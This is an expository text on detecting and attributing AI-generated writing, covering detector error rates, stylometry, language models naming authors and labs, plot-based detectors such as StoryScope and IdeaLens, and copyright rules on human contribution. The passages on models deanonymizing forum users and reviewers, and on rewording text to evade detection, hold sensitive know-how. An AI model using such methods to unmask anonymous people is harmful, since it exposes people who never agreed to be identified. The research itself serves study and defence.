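The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. If the false positive rate in this pool were 12%, the corrected share would be 17%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran Pangram 3.3 on every chapter of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They chose the books at random after excluding those that hardly sold. Pangram splits each chapter into passages, and the researchers counted every passage it did not label human-written. These passages made up more than a quarter of the text in 20.0% of the books and a smaller share in 17.1%, while the other 62.9% had none. The researchers report a false positive rate of 0.04% and a miss rate of 0.14% for Pangram, and correcting for errors that small leaves the 20% unchanged.

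The 20% may include novels that people wrote themselves, because Pangram counts lightly AI-assisted passages towards the total. A novel that its author wrote alone and then had a chatbot smooth throughout can land in the same group as one generated from a prompt. The middle group may also include entirely human novels, because a long book gives the program many chances to make a mistake. If the program has an independent 0.04% chance of wrongly flagging each passage in a 200-passage novel, it will flag at least one passage in about 8% of entirely human novels. That would account for about five of the 17 percentage points. Such errors are very unlikely to push a human novel over the 25% line unless its author happens to write like a model throughout.

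The books with the most AI text make up 20% of the sample but about 12% of sales in the period around launch. But their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a margin of about one percentage point. The estimate uses 5.1 million pages from 2019 onwards and a more elaborate version of the same correction. The researchers estimated separate false positive rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of website, mainly from pages published before 2022, when hardly any machine text existed. They took the detection rates from texts of known origin. They also allowed the error rates to shift after 2022, which partly protects the estimate if human style is changing.

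The subtraction matters most where machine text is rare. In the control period, the free detector's flags alone would have put the machine-written share at about 8% when it was close to zero. An error of that size would be larger than the corrected share for US government pages in August 2026 (5.8%), but much smaller than the share for commercial .com pages (29.5%).

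## Naming the model or the person behind a text

Telling human from machine writing means choosing between two answers, while *attribution* means naming the particular model or person. The candidates may be dozens of models or millions of people, so each one starts out far less likely. Suppose that 10,000 people are equally likely to have written an unsigned poem, and that a clue is 194 times as likely to appear if Rosa wrote it as if one of the others did. The clue raises the probability that Rosa is the author from 0.01% to about 2%. A flag of the same strength in the prize example raised the probability of machine writing from 1% to 66%, because the starting probability was higher.

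Developers can collect millions of examples of machine prose to train a detector, but one person may have published only a few stories, or none.

### Comparing a text with known work

Scholars were attributing texts by counting words decades before language models existed. According to Stamatatos (2008), the most influential study was Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 work on the Federalist Papers, American political essays from the 1780s. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had both claimed to have written the same twelve essays. Mosteller and Wallace compared how often each man used common words such as "and" and "to" in essays that were certainly his, and concluded that Madison wrote the disputed ones. Such *function words* are useful because their frequency depends little on the subject.

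The standard version of the method is *Delta*, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) defines it as an average of differences between z-scores. A word's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its frequency in one text is above or below the average for all the texts in the comparison. To calculate Delta, take the gap between the disputed text's z-score and a candidate's for each word, ignoring its sign, and average the gaps. The made-up example below uses three words, but a real test would use a hundred or more.

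| Word | Disputed text | Writer A | Writer B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| of | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| but | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Delta | | | | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The disputed text is closer to Writer A.

In *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, Suddaby and Ross (2026) applied methods of this kind to the novel, which was published anonymously in 1818. Some readers, beginning with Walter Scott, have credited it to Mary Shelley's husband Percy. At least 4,000 to 5,000 of its 72,000 words are in Percy's handwriting in the draft, but handwriting cannot settle the question, because Mary sometimes copied out works he had composed. Suddaby and Ross compared the novel with six other works by Mary, two novels by Percy, and books by people around them. *Frankenstein* fell among Mary's works and was closest to *Valperga*,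 her next published novel. In one analysis that compared three-character sequences instead of words, they could not tell whether *Frankenstein* was closer to Mary's novels or to those of her father, William Godwin, but it was still far from Percy's.

The method works well with a short, fixed list of candidates and plenty of text from each. One candidate always comes out closest, even if the true author is not on the list. The samples should also be the same kind of writing as the disputed text. Suddaby and Ross left out Percy's essays because they were so unlike his novels that including them made the attributions less accurate.

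Attribution is also less reliable for short texts. Eder (2015), in *Does size matter?*, found that stable results required about 5,000 words for novels in English and several other languages. A follow-up, *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, lowered this to under 2,000 words for texts with a clear authorial signal, but a few novels never matched their real authors at any length. In a well-known 2013 case, Patrick Juola used stylometry, the statistical study of style, to identify J. K. Rowling as the author of a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. When *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same* (2024) retested the case, some forms of Delta worked and others gave uncertain results.

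Delta also identifies the main writer but can miss a second one. *Frankenstein* still grouped with Mary's other books despite Percy's few thousand words, and the 1831 edition, which includes changes by Godwin, looked almost the same as the first. A model's contribution to a mostly human novel could similarly go unnoticed.

A newer version uses surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, instead of word counts. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The same test supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

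If an established writer is accused of using AI, a publisher could compare the new book with the writer's books from before 2022. This only works if the writer wrote the earlier books. Thélyson Orélien's 2013 column, for example, was plagiarised, so it would be useless as a sample of his style.

### Which lab's model

General-purpose models can try to name the source of a single text without a list of candidates or any samples. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write a total of 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts, then asked five leading models to name the source of each.

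| Model naming the source | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from eight other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

According to the explanations that came with the answers, GPT models hedge and write aphorisms, Claude ends its stories quietly and puts spaces around dashes, and Gemini piles up adjectives and mixes curly with straight quotation marks. Ordinary copy-editing would remove some of these marks. Naming the exact model is much harder. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same lab.

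The errors on texts from the other eight labs mostly reflect real similarities in style. Fable 5.2 correctly traced 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but none by its successor, Kimi K3. All three of the best-performing models attributed nearly every K3 text to Claude. The likely reason is *distillation*, or training one model on another's output, since US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained K3 on data from a Claude model. Desai and colleagues used Delta to check whether the attributing models were instead falling back on a familiar name when they did not recognise a text. The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's, the more often they attributed its texts to Claude, with a correlation of 0.85.

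The 99.8% therefore overstates how reliable an answer of "Anthropic" is. In this test, Fable 5.2 also gave that answer for about 18% of the texts from the eight smaller labs, and only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers were right. The test pool was unusual, since more than half of the texts came from those labs. If the three large labs had each produced 30% of the texts and the smaller labs 10% together, about 94% of the "Anthropic" answers would have been right at the same error rates.

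### Which person

To test whether models could name a text's author, Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, because the texts had either never been public or had appeared after 22 September 2026. The largest group was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. One of the researchers had co-chaired the conference's programme, and he ran that part of the experiment himself so that his colleagues would not see the reviews.

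Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews without a list of candidates. Giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. When the reviewer was on the list, the model was right about nine times in ten.

Given Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right username 31% of the time. It was right 69% of the time for people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, and 2% of the time for those with none. The results for 206 new stories and novel excerpts also depended heavily on how well known the author was, measured by ratings on Goodreads, a book review site.

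| Ratings of the author's books | Stories | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodreads profile | 71 | 4% | 0% |
| Under 100 | 39 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 to 999 | 34 | 24% | 9% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 28 | 50% | 21% |
| Over 10,000 | 34 | 100% | 91% |

Exposure in training probably explains this. A model that has processed many texts under one name can associate that name with certain subjects and turns of phrase. The companies do not let outsiders inspect their training data, so Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. These ratings predicted success better than the other measures the researchers compared, such as activity on Reddit. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but did not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unknown.

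Unlike a count of function words, the models use a text's content as well as its style. When a public peer review cited the reviewer's own work, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time, compared with 17% when it did not. But content alone is seldom enough to identify the author. For 34 recent papers in computational linguistics, Opus 5.5 named an author 53% of the time from the title and abstract, and 76% of the time from the full text. In fiction, Fable 5.2 attributed a new *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates based on its subject, its fragmentary sentences and its menacing speech without quotation marks.

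Each model also stated its confidence in its answer. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was too cautious, stating 17% on average and being right 27% of the time. On the quarter of texts where it stated 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% on average and was right 5% of the time. A model's stated confidence is therefore meaningful only if someone has tested the model on texts of known authorship.

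Repeating the question also helps separate right names from wrong ones. Over five runs on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right name every time for almost all the users it rated most familiar, while many of its wrong names changed from run to run.

### What a match is worth to a prize or a publisher

Suppose a publisher removes a famous novelist's name from her manuscript and asks a leading model who wrote it. If the model names her with a confidence that has proved reliable, that is real evidence that the prose is hers. If it doesn't name her, the publisher has reason to ask questions, since Fable 5.2 recognised all 34 stories by authors with over 10,000 ratings. But 34 stories is a small sample, so the model's true miss rate could still be about 8%, and the novelist may have tried a new genre.

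The test is almost useless on a first-time writer's story. A model will usually fail to name the author whether or not AI wrote it, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leaves the odds almost unchanged. Prize entries and unsolicited manuscripts come largely from first-time writers, who also have the least earlier work for Delta to use.

Wrong attributions can harm writers. Desai and colleagues told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, and 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong names given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. At that rate, a prize that checked 10,000 stories would receive about 30 such names, and a jury might take one as a sign that the entrant had copied a famous author.

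A match is also weaker evidence when someone may have imitated the author on purpose, though how easily imitation works depends on the method. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, prompted six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers and measured whether the results were as close to each reviewer's own texts as two texts by one person usually are. Most models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the reviewers' writing samples. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with GPT-4o. More elaborate attacks on authorship verification systems have succeeded up to 78% of the time, according to an earlier study that Gupta and Ishihara cite.

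Fine-tuning is more effective, as the imitations of fifty authors suggested. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on nineteenth-century novelists. A separate program trained to recognise those novelists attributed most of the generated text to the intended novelist. Fine-tuning needs a large body of an author's work, so the writers a model can recognise most reliably are also among the easiest to imitate.

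A model can sometimes imitate a person's style without being given samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two Reddit comments in that person's style. For 45% of the 166 accounts that the model rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target.

### The cost to anonymity

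The same ability exposes people who never agreed to be tested. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft. The model named her as the most likely author, even when a friend ran the test on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the training data. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

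Web search extends the risk to people who hardly appear in a model's training data. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

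Blind judging is vulnerable too. A juror who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote an anonymous entry could just as easily ask who wrote it, and would probably get the right answer if the entrant were famous. Models rarely refuse such requests when a program sends them directly. Fable 5.2 declined to answer for about 1% of the Reddit comments sent this way, but for about a quarter when the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

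Writers who want to stay anonymous can have a model reword their text, but this protects them only partly. In tests by Desai and colleagues, rewording cut Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the author from 41% to about 16% on private peer reviews, but only from 20% to about 16% on stories. A detector may also flag the reworded text as machine-written, because the wording is now the model's.

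## Detecting machine origin in plots and ideas

Rewording a text changes its style but usually leaves its plot or argument intact. A test based on plots and arguments might therefore still work after editing that defeats a test of style. It would also help with idea provenance, the question of who decided what a text says.

People argued over that question in August 2026. Roush (2026), in *WSJ op-ed from hedge fund manager written by AI*, reports that the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller had published a column in The Wall Street Journal criticising Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. Hensher (2026), in *Stanley Druckenmiller’s AI use signals a bleak future for writing*, quotes phrases that amused one reader, such as "There is a quieter cost, too". Pangram rated the column 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI. Nover (2026),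 in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reports that the Journal did not tell readers about the AI, even after he confirmed it. Paul Gigot, who edits its opinion pages, said that what mattered was whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument", and that nobody could doubt the column was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

Gigot was defending the column's ideas, regardless of who chose the words. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that he offered no chat logs or other evidence of how the column came about. They see the same concern with the source of ideas in newer rules on AI use, such as those of the publisher Springer Nature. Jenna Russell, who led the StoryScope study, told 404 Media (*AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*) that many teachers and readers don't much mind AI in the writing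 process but do care whether a person is "behind the heart of it".

### Turning stories into answers

Russell and colleagues built StoryScope to test whether plots alone can distinguish human stories from machine ones. They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a prompt that might have produced each one. One prompt was for a story about Dr Temperance Brennan, who examines burned human remains for the police in Charlotte. Five models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI, each wrote a story from every prompt. With the human originals, the collection contained about 61,600 stories, averaging about 4,750 words each.

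The researchers set aside 600 stories, six for each of 100 prompts, to develop their questions. GPT-5.1 converted each story into a template with fields for the characters' motives, the causal links between events, flashbacks, and withheld information. It then compared the six versions for each prompt, without author labels, and proposed multiple-choice questions on which they differed, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events resolve the plot. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which they call features.

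Gemini 3 Flash read every story in full and answered the questions. As a check, two people answered 240 of the same items, and on average they agreed with the model slightly more than with each other.

The last step was to train a classifier on the answers alone. The main version left out the 47 questions about style and used the other 257. The table gives its scores on 8,262 stories from prompts not used in training. For comparison, the table also gives scores for versions that used other sets of questions and for a program that used the raw text. All scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

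| What the classifier used | Human or machine | Which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 257 narrative features | 93.2 | 68.4 |
| 30 "core" narrative features | 84.8 | 46.5 |
| 39 style features | 85.8 | 60.4 |
| All 304 features | 96.0 | 77.3 |
| The raw text (ModernBERT, a trained classifier) | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Random guessing among the six sources would score about 17, so a score of 68.4 means that each source has recognisable storytelling habits. Events escalate least in Claude's stories, and GPT tends to move a plot along through gossip. Most errors were confusions among Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi.

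The score of 93.2 is strong evidence that human and machine plots differ, but the classifier would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The published scores imply that it misclassified about 11% of the human stories as machine-written and about 2% of the machine stories as human-written. In the prize example, where models wrote 1% of the entries, only about 8% of the entries it flagged would be machine-written.

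Polishing did little to disguise machine-made plots. When the researchers had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and redundant exposition, the classifier's score on them fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. But these edits weren't meant to hide the plots' origin, and a writer who knew the list of features could easily remove some of them.

### How the plots differ

The 30 core features are the ones that most reliably separated human stories from those of all five models. The table shows some of them, with the percentage of stories that had each one.

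| Feature | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Characters mostly show emotion through the body | 38% | 81% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The story names a specific text, author or other work | 47% | 24% |
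| The story treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

Human stories also jump around in time more, use more locations, and more often contain a revelation that changes the meaning of earlier scenes. Machine stories tend to have a single chain of events, a tidy ending, and then an explanation of what the events meant.

Some of these features are closer to prose than to plot. An editor can replace "her chest tightened" with "she was afraid" in seconds, or cut a final sentence that states the lesson just as quickly. Adding a subplot or moving the ending to the start means rewriting the story. Russell and colleagues argue that narrative features are hard to edit away, and their argument is much stronger for structural features like these last two.

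The prompts may also explain part of the moralising. Gemini was instructed to convey each story's essence and theme, so the models were given the theme before they started writing. The Brennan prompt includes the phrase "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead", and a model given such a line is likely to work it into the story. The human authors had no such instruction.

Length could also have confounded the result, because three of the models wrote stories that averaged about half the length of the human ones. When the researchers compared human and machine stories of similar length, the classifier's score stayed at 93.2.

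### The sameness of machine plots

Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story's set of features was by averaging its distance from the 25 most similar stories in a large pool. Of the six stories for each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

This measure favours human stories somewhat, because machine stories made up five-sixths of the pool and so each had more potential close relatives. But human stories were also more varied in a comparison without that flaw. They were on average 22% farther from the centre of their own group than machine stories were from theirs. Some of that variety arises because a great many people wrote the human stories, while each model is more like one very prolific writer.

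A jury still could not conclude from an unusual plot that a person invented it. Human stories in the test were much more likely than machine stories to be among the rarest 1%, but there were five times as many machine stories, so that 1% included 42 stories by people and 41 by models.

Other researchers have also found that AI-generated stories vary little. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote for many countries. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone living in or returning to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. Brigham, working in Elkins's laboratory, compared five systems and found that the same names, occupations and themes recurred and that most immigrant characters headed for Chicago or New York. Hernandez Brito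 found that expert prompting changed which conventions appeared but did not reliably make the plots seem more diverse.

Elkins cautions that several of these studies used ordinary chat windows, default settings and generic requests. In her lab's work on whole novels, the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on how people prompted it and what tools they used. Sameness may therefore be a better sign of machine origin when a story came from a one-sentence prompt than when someone spent weeks steering the model.

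### Reducing a document to its outline

StoryScope works only on fiction, and the plot and prose of each of its training stories came from the same source. It was never tested on stories with a person's plot and a model's prose. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, a detector that covers eight kinds of long writing, including fiction, news, reviews and essays, and designed tests to separate ideas from prose.

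Nobody has a large collection of texts with reliable labels for who had the ideas. Labels for who wrote the prose are easy to get, so the researchers used those and changed the classifier's input. They began with a million English web pages of at least 500 words that Pangram 3.3.2 had labelled either fully human or fully AI-generated. They assumed that the ideas and the prose on a page usually came from the same source.

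A Gemini model then reduced each page to an outline. Each item has a role, such as "Evidence" or "Rebuttal", and a sentence or so of content. The outline of Druckenmiller's column has 17 items. The first is an "Event Account" of the Treasury's announcement that it would double its purchases of long-dated bonds, and the second is an "Evaluation" that calls the purchases an attempt to manage prices.

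Outlines can keep some of the original wording, so a Gemini model paraphrased all of them for training. After paraphrasing, Pangram 4 classified only 0.3% of the outline text from human pages as human, down from 8.5%. The researchers then trained IdeaLens to predict Pangram's label for the original page from the paraphrased outline alone, so the classifier had to rely on the content.

To check that the outlines made the difference, they trained a matching program, ProseLens, on the same pages and labels but gave it the full text instead of outlines. They set both programs to wrongly flag about 1% of human-written pages.

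When the words and ideas of a text come from the same source, IdeaLens does slightly worse than detectors that analyze the prose. It caught an average of 91.1% across 19 sets of machine-written texts, compared with 97.3% for Pangram 4. It did better than prose detectors in languages where they struggle, because Gemini writes the outline in English whatever the language of the original. Of the texts that a model wrote in Amharic when given only a topic, IdeaLens caught 96% and Pangram 4 caught none.

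### Separating ideas from prose

The first test, IdeaShift, started with 237 human-written and 263 machine-written web pages. For each page, Rajendhran and colleagues wrote six prompts, each giving more of the page's content than the last, and had a model write a new document from each prompt, so the wording was always the model's. One source was a blog post about a winter meal at a restaurant in a refurbished hotel. The least detailed prompt was just a request for a dining and lifestyle post reviewing a restaurant visit, while the most detailed listed all 15 points of the original in order. The table shows the percentage of documents that each program flagged.

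| What the model received | IdeaLens, human source | Pangram 4, human source | IdeaLens, machine source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document and subject | 94.9% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Also the main themes | 86.1% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Also the order of the parts | 78.9% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Themes and full outline, with freedom to add | 23.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
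| Full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% | 98.5% |

As the model was given more of the human plan, IdeaLens flagged fewer of the results, while Pangram 4 still flagged nearly all of them, as a prose detector should. Detailed plans from a machine source did not lower IdeaLens's rate (last column), so it is not simply reacting to detailed prompts. Its rate dropped sharply when the prompt supplied the human plan's content as well as its structure.

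The test also indicates that IdeaLens does more than recognize the subjects people tend to ask chatbots to write about. It could have learned only those subjects, because human and machine pages on the web differ in subject and the researchers, unlike Pangram's developers, did not pair them by topic in the training data. But IdeaLens flagged only 3.4% of the human source pages, compared with 94.9% of machine documents on the same subjects.

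The bottom row is less impressive than it looks because the model's plan there was an outline from the same kind of extraction that IdeaLens relies on, and the new document kept 99% of the outline's points. When Gemini turned that document back into an outline, IdeaLens received nearly the same list as it would have for the original page. A real person's plan is more likely to be a few notes, with gaps that the model fills. Rosa gave her model eight scenes for a story of about 3,000 words, far fewer points per page than the restaurant post had, so her story might fall between the 79% and 24% rows.

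IdeaLens did well on the easier case of texts that a model had only touched up. It flagged 0.5% of a set of student essays to which a model had made minor corrections, while Pangram 4 flagged 54.6%. A school that lets students polish their writing with AI but not take ideas from it would want a detector like IdeaLens.

TwiceTold tests the reverse arrangement, in which a person writes up a machine's ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 stories of about 500 words, and the researchers extracted an outline of each. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members then wrote the stories from the outlines in their own words, in person, without seeing the model's versions. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories (68%), and Pangram 4 flagged four (8%). Both detectors flagged nearly all the model's originals.

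With only 50 stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could be from about 54% to 79%. The writers were also told to follow the outline as closely as possible and add little, and they kept 94% of its points. Someone who freely developed a chatbot's premise would keep far less. Most of the stories IdeaLens missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of the invented world.

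IdeaLens was responding partly to names. GPT-5.6 Sol often calls characters Mara and towns Bellweather, and when the researchers substituted random names, the average score that IdeaLens gave the human-written stories fell from about 80% to 69%. Pangram 4's four flags probably came from such names too. When IdeaLens read the full stories instead of their outlines, it flagged only three, perhaps because the full text showed more of what the writers had added. General models can now do better. In the comparison by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the machine ideas in 49 of 50 such stories.

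### Old stories, new models

Both projects compared groups that differ in more than their use of AI. Professionals wrote the human stories in StoryScope before language models were in use, and editors chose them for published anthologies. The machine stories were single drafts from a short prompt, neither revised nor selected for quality. An amateur's story might well have the same tidy plot and stated moral as the machine stories.

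The evidence on essays is more reassuring. IdeaLens flagged only 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English, and one of about 10,000 web pages from 2019. But the essays are not stories, and neither project tested a large set of recent amateur fiction.

The labels are another weakness of IdeaLens. Suppose the owner of a garage tells a chatbot what he knows about brake pads and posts the article it writes. Pangram would correctly label the prose as machine-made, and IdeaLens would learn to treat the owner's knowledge as a machine's. Dropping pages with mixed labels does not remove such cases, because the chatbot wrote all the prose. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not measure its effect on the results.

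IdeaLens's results on newer models cast doubt on Russell and colleagues' expectation that narrative features would outlast stylistic ones as models change. It caught 97% of the StoryScope stories by older models, but only 78.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra and about 51% by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram 4 still caught at least 99% from each newer model. ProseLens's detection rate fell even further on the two Claude models, so the drop probably reflects outdated training data. The content of machine stories seems to change between model generations, as their style does.

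The same text can also receive different verdicts because the extraction step varies from run to run. Only about half of the documents with scores close to the threshold received the same verdict in all five runs, compared with 94% of randomly chosen documents.

### When a flagged idea is only a common one

Rajendhran and colleagues compared the outline items that IdeaLens scored as most human and most machine-like to see what it responds to. A human review of a camera pointed out that the battery hatch is blocked when the camera is on a tripod. A machine review of a speaker praised its "premium audio fidelity", which could describe any speaker. Machine items also tended to promise too much and leave out drawbacks. Advice that fits any problem and a lesson that fits any story were among the traits that counted towards a machine verdict.

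These traits describe generic thinking, which is also common in people. Someone who writes a fable follows one line of events and states a moral because the form calls for it. In the StoryScope corpus, more than half of the professional human stories had no subplots, and about half had a narrator who commented on the theme. A detector may therefore flag a story only because its author had a conventional idea.

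IdeaLens also flagged Druckenmiller's column, scoring it 98.3%, above the threshold of 86.3%. Like any detector's score, that number is not the probability that the accusation is true. Rajendhran and colleagues say the score is not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece.

In the IdeaShift results, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of documents when the model received only a subject, 86.1% when it received the main themes, and 6.8% when it received a complete human outline. If these results carry over to opinion columns, the flag is about 14 times as likely if Druckenmiller typed in only a topic as if he dictated every point, but only about 1.1 times as likely as if he supplied both a topic and a thesis. The flag would therefore barely affect the chance that the thesis was his.

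One of Gigot's two claims could be true here and the other false. The column could express Druckenmiller's genuine opinion, that the Treasury should stop holding down bond yields, even if a model supplied most of the steps in the argument, such as the comparison with the caps on yields between 1942 and 1951 and the call to phase in reforms of public benefits. The column also refers to his earlier warnings about government spending, so he may have made some of these points for years, and a model could have produced them because they were already familiar. His past speeches and interviews would show which arguments he had used before, and the chat log would show which ones he gave the model.

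## Measuring how much of a text came from the person

Druckenmiller's chat log would probably show that he gave the model some of the column's points and that the model added others. Neither "AI-generated" nor "his own" would describe such a column well, and a reader would want to know how much of it was his. Two recent scores are meant to quantify this. One measures how well a person's prompt predicts the finished text, and the other how far the text goes beyond what a model would write from the task alone. Copyright law faces a similar problem, but it counts different contributions than either score does.

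### The copyright standard

Under the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), what a person owns in a partly AI-generated work depends on how much control they had over its expressive elements, meaning its particular words, images or sounds rather than the ideas behind them. A person who only uses AI as an aid keeps full copyright, and nobody has copyright in material that AI generated entirely. Between these extremes, copyright covers only what the person contributed.

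The US Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to make that person the author of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the same prompt can lead to many different results. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The cat's breed, size and pose all came from the model, as did the human hand holding the newspaper. The Office compares revising a prompt to re-rolling dice, and says that doing it many times doesn't help because copyright protects original expression, not effort.

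Three kinds of contribution can count: a person's own work that remains perceptible in the output, creative selection and arrangement, and sufficiently original changes to what the model produced. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn mask with roses into an image generator and registered the result, but the registration covers only the drawing still visible in it. For a comic book illustrated with the image generator Midjourney, the Office protected the human-written text and the choice and placement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Under these rules, Rosa could claim her 600-word ending and perhaps her arrangement of the scenes, but not her basic idea for the smuggler story.

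The courts have so far settled only the easiest case, in which a work is said to have no human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a federal court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that the applicant said a computer had created autonomously. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case, and TCAM Today's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) treats it as settled that an AI cannot be an author.

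*Allen v. Perlmutter*, still pending in late May 2026, concerns how much prompting makes a person an author. Jason Allen used more than 600 Midjourney prompts to refine an image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*, he argues that using AI is no different from using a camera. In January the government asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial (U.S. Copyright Office, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

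Other countries give prompting more weight. Japanese guidelines list the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as relevant factors. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of an AI-generated image because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result. Allen's 600 prompts might make him an author in Beijing but not in Washington, even though everyone agrees about what he did. A numerical score cannot resolve this disagreement, because whoever designs it must also decide which contributions matter.

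### How much the prompt explains

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026), Yueqi Xie and colleagues define human contribution in terms of surprisal. If a person's input makes the finished text easy to predict, they reason, most of the information in the text came from the person. If the text is still surprising to a model that has the input, most of the information came from the model that wrote it. With *x* for the input and *y* for the text, the score is

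φ = 1 − *I*(*y*|*x*) / *I*(*y*)

where *I*(*y*) is the text's surprisal without the input and *I*(*y*|*x*) is its surprisal when the model also has the input.

Suppose a text has 100 nats of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it. Then φ is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, so the prompt accounts for 60% of the surprisal. A nat is the unit of surprisal when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits, and the choice of unit does not affect φ.

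Xie and colleagues tested the score on prompts that supplied less and less of the text, and the score fell in the expected order. It also agreed with 96% of human judgements about which of two texts had more human contribution. Amin, Lu and Yin reproduced the ordering in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026), using 30 news items and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

| What the person supplied | Average φ |
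|---|---|
| A full draft to polish | 0.85 |
| A summary | 0.71 |
| A title | 0.54 |
| A subject | 0.49 |

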